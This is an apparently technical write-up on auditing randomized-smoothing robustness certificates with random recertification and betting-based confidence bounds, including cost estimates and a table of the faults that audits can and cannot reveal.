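Checking a certificate takes additional computation but no human label. A certificate with radius R is unsupported if the true probability of its class under noise is below Φ(R/σ). An unsupported certificate may still be true, but every false certificate is unsupported, so an upper limit on the share of unsupported certificates also applies to the share of false ones.

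Election audits provide a template. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes an audit in which officials draw paper ballots at random, without putting them back, and update a confidence sequence for the winner's share after each one. They confirm the reported winner once the lower limit exceeds one half. If it never does, they count every ballot. The probability of confirming a wrong result is therefore at most a chosen α, and officials may keep drawing ballots for extra assurance.

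A certificate audit could work in the same way:

1. Store every issued certificate with its input, class, radius, noise level and model version.
2. After a fixed period, such as a month, draw certificates at random from the complete list.
3. Recertify each one with many more fresh noisy copies, such as a million instead of 100,000.
4. Record 0 if the new lower bound on the class's probability is at least Φ(R/σ), and 1 otherwise. Update the upper limit on the average.

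The guarantee comes from the random draw, so it holds however the certificates were produced and even if an attacker chose some of the inputs. The service must not be able to predict the draw, or a dishonest operator could take extra care with the certificates due for audit.

Processing a million copies takes about 18 minutes at the 2019 ImageNet speed, so auditing 10,000 certificates takes at most about 3,060 GPU-hours, 10% of the time needed to certify a million images. A betting test would finish most of these audits much sooner.

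#### How low the limit can go

After n clean audits, the unsupported share is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, just as n passed test prompts limit a language model's failure rate. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions this "rule of three" in its review of work on unobserved events, along with the older warning that zero observed events don't imply zero risk. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 6.9/n, or 0.069% after 10,000 clean audits.

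That figure is valid only if the operator fixed the number of audits in advance. For a limit that holds after every audit, the operator can use the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. It extends the earlier betting test on votes to any observations Xᵢ between 0 and 1. In the game for a mean of m, the gambler's wealth after t observations is

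K(m) = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − m)).

Here λᵢ is the bet on observation i, which should be negative to show that m is too high. If λᵢ = −c/(1 − m), where c is the share of the wealth at risk, a clean audit multiplies the wealth by 1 + cm/(1 − m) and a failed one multiplies it by 1 − c. The upper limit is the highest m at which the wealth is still below 1,000.

Checking the results continually loosens the limit by an amount that depends on the bets. The next table gives limits on the unsupported share after 10,000 audits, at 99.9% confidence. The last column shows the limits when one early audit failed.

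| Bets | No failed audits | One failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| None (number of audits fixed in advance) | 0.069% | 0.092% |
| Everything, every time | 0.069% | The limit never falls again |
| Half of the wealth, every time | 0.138% | 0.152% |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov stakes | 0.121% | 0.155% |
| Starting wealth split between the second and fourth rows | 0.076% | 0.163% |

Staking everything has no drawback while the audits are clean, but the first failure leaves the gambler with no money to continue. The last strategy avoids ruin by splitting the initial wealth in two, which adds only ln 2 (about 0.7) to the 6.9 in the formula. An operator who expects very few failures should probably choose this strategy.

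Because the method accepts any numbers between 0 and 1, a segmentation service could record, for each image, the share of pixel certificates it fails to confirm. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adapt the bets to drawing without replacement by updating the mean of the remaining items after each draw. For a list of a million certificates, drawing without replacement makes little difference after 10,000 clean audits, lowering the fixed-size limit from 690 unsupported certificates to 687. After 500,000 clean audits, it lowers the limit from 13 to 9.

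These limits are most useful when a service issues few certificates. For the earlier service with only 1,000 robust inputs, the count bound that needs no audit allowed up to 59% of certificates to be false. But that service issues at most about 1,900 certificates, so its operator can audit them all in about 580 GPU-hours.

For a service that already certifies at α = 10⁻⁹, an audit can't improve on the guarantee against sampling error. To show with 99.9% confidence that at most one in a billion certificates is unsupported, the operator would need 6.9 billion clean audits. At 18 minutes each, these would take one GPU about 240,000 years. The audit is still useful for checking the code and the noise.

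*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies betting before launch to a related quantity, the probability of a failure that the tests have not yet revealed. Because nobody knows how many tests to run before starting to bet, the method divides the betting capital among many starting times, with less for the later ones.

#### Errors in the audit itself

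Recertification also relies on sampling, so it can wrongly confirm an unsupported certificate. If the probability of this is at most α′ per audit, an audit detects an unsupported certificate with probability at least 1 − α′. Dividing the limit by 1 − α′ corrects for the certificates that audits miss. At α′ = 0.001, this raises the 0.069% limit by about a thousandth of its value and leaves the 99.9% confidence unchanged. An operator who also wants to promise that every confirmed certificate is true needs a smaller α′. With 10,000 audits at α′ = 10⁻⁷, the chance of any wrong confirmation is at most 0.1%.

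The opposite mistake, failing to confirm a supported certificate, is safe but raises the limit. For a preset radius of σ, CERTIFY needs about 84,490 of 100,000 votes (84.49%), and the audit needs about 842,500 of a million (84.25%). Because the audit requires a slightly smaller share, it will confirm nearly all supported certificates.

Certificates that report the largest possible radius are harder to audit. The original radius already allows for an unlucky sample, and the audit has to allow for one again. With another 100,000 copies, the new radius would be smaller about half the time even if nothing were wrong. With a million copies, about 2% of certificates would typically remain unconfirmed, so the limit couldn't fall below 2%. Rounding the reported radii down to multiples of 0.05 removes most of this problem.

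Failing to confirm a certificate doesn't prove it false. Proving it false takes enough samples at another input within the radius to establish a different class there, as *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* argues. Khilji and colleagues did this for the 12 false certificates they found in a released model. They drew fresh samples at both the original and perturbed inputs and kept the chance of any error across all the results to 0.1%. The lengths of the perturbations were 86% to 99% of a lower bound on the stated radius, so the certificates were wrong only near their edges.

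### What the evidence can reveal

The operator can detect some problems without recertification. The service records every abstention, so the operator can apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm to the abstention rate without labels. Suppose the alarm threshold is 12% and the true rate is 15% from the first day. By Wald's formula, detecting this at a false-alarm level of 0.1% takes about 1,700 queries, and practical methods need somewhat more. The alarm doesn't show whether the cause is an attack or a new camera, but either would increase the load on the fallback.

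A change in the inputs can also give early warning. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that when a monitor compares each input with all earlier ones, inputs that arrive after a change gradually enter the comparison group and start to look normal. Comparing with a fixed reference set avoids this. A change in the inputs can invalidate a proxy's calibration, but not CERTIFY's guarantee, which holds for each input separately.

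An audit can test that calibration by running the full certificate on a random sample of the traffic. For example, the CIFAR-10 proxy of Zargarbashi and colleagues at radius 0.12 has an allowed clean error rate of 2.97%. If an unlucky calibration set has raised the true rate to 4.1%, the audit needs about 3,500 random queries to detect it at a 0.1% false-alarm level. Only approved queries can be errors, so about 1,600 need the full certificate. That takes some 3 million runs of the classifier, compared with 51 million for a million queries. A service using Park and colleagues' replacement for sampling would need a similar check, because they also calibrate it only once and expect it to take about 100,000 queries to save as much computation as its training used.

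Whether recertification reveals a fault in the software depends on what the audit shares with the service:

| Problem | Would recertification reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Too many sampling errors | Yes |
| A faulty or altered random number generator | Only if the audit uses a different generator |
| A wrong formula, such as a wrong denominator | Only if the audit uses separately written code |
| A classifier that exploits rounding | Only if the audit uses whole-number noise |
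| An attack larger than the certified radius | No |
| The same wrong class throughout the certified region | No |

An audit that recomputes certificates with an independent random number generator would easily catch an altered one. Even the attack by Dahiya and colleagues that inflated the fewest radii overstated 4% of all radii by more than half, so a random sample of 170 certificates would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one of those. If the audit reuses the service's code and generator, it also repeats their faults, so even thousands of clean results are not evidence that those faults are absent.

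Random audits are also poor at finding a few targeted failures. If an attacker has obtained 100 false certificates among a million, 10,000 random audits have a 37% chance of missing them all. The operator can audit suspicious groups more often, such as new accounts or inputs close to the threshold, and weight the results as Gibbs and colleagues do.

Attacking the service's own classifier is another possible check, but surviving an attack is weak evidence. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared certified accuracy with the share of correctly classified inputs that withstood an attack. The share that withstood the attack was higher in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper calls this a consistency check and not a proof, partly because certified accuracy is calculated over all inputs, including those the model misclassified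 from the start. The attacks and the certificates also measured perturbations differently.

### Use in deployed systems

Two searches of research preprints found no report of a deployed service auditing its robustness certificates. The searches didn't cover company documents or the news, where an operator may have described such an audit. The closest work didn't involve a live service. For example, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* measured certification on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4, with speedups of up to 494 times over ordinary smoothing.

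Tools for the statistical part already exist. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for monitoring weekly batches of production traffic using a few human labels and many synthetic ones. The library's false-alarm guarantee is only approximate, and the approximation is good only if each batch has enough labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that nobody had yet used anytime-valid methods to judge whether the evidence used to govern AI systems is still adequate.
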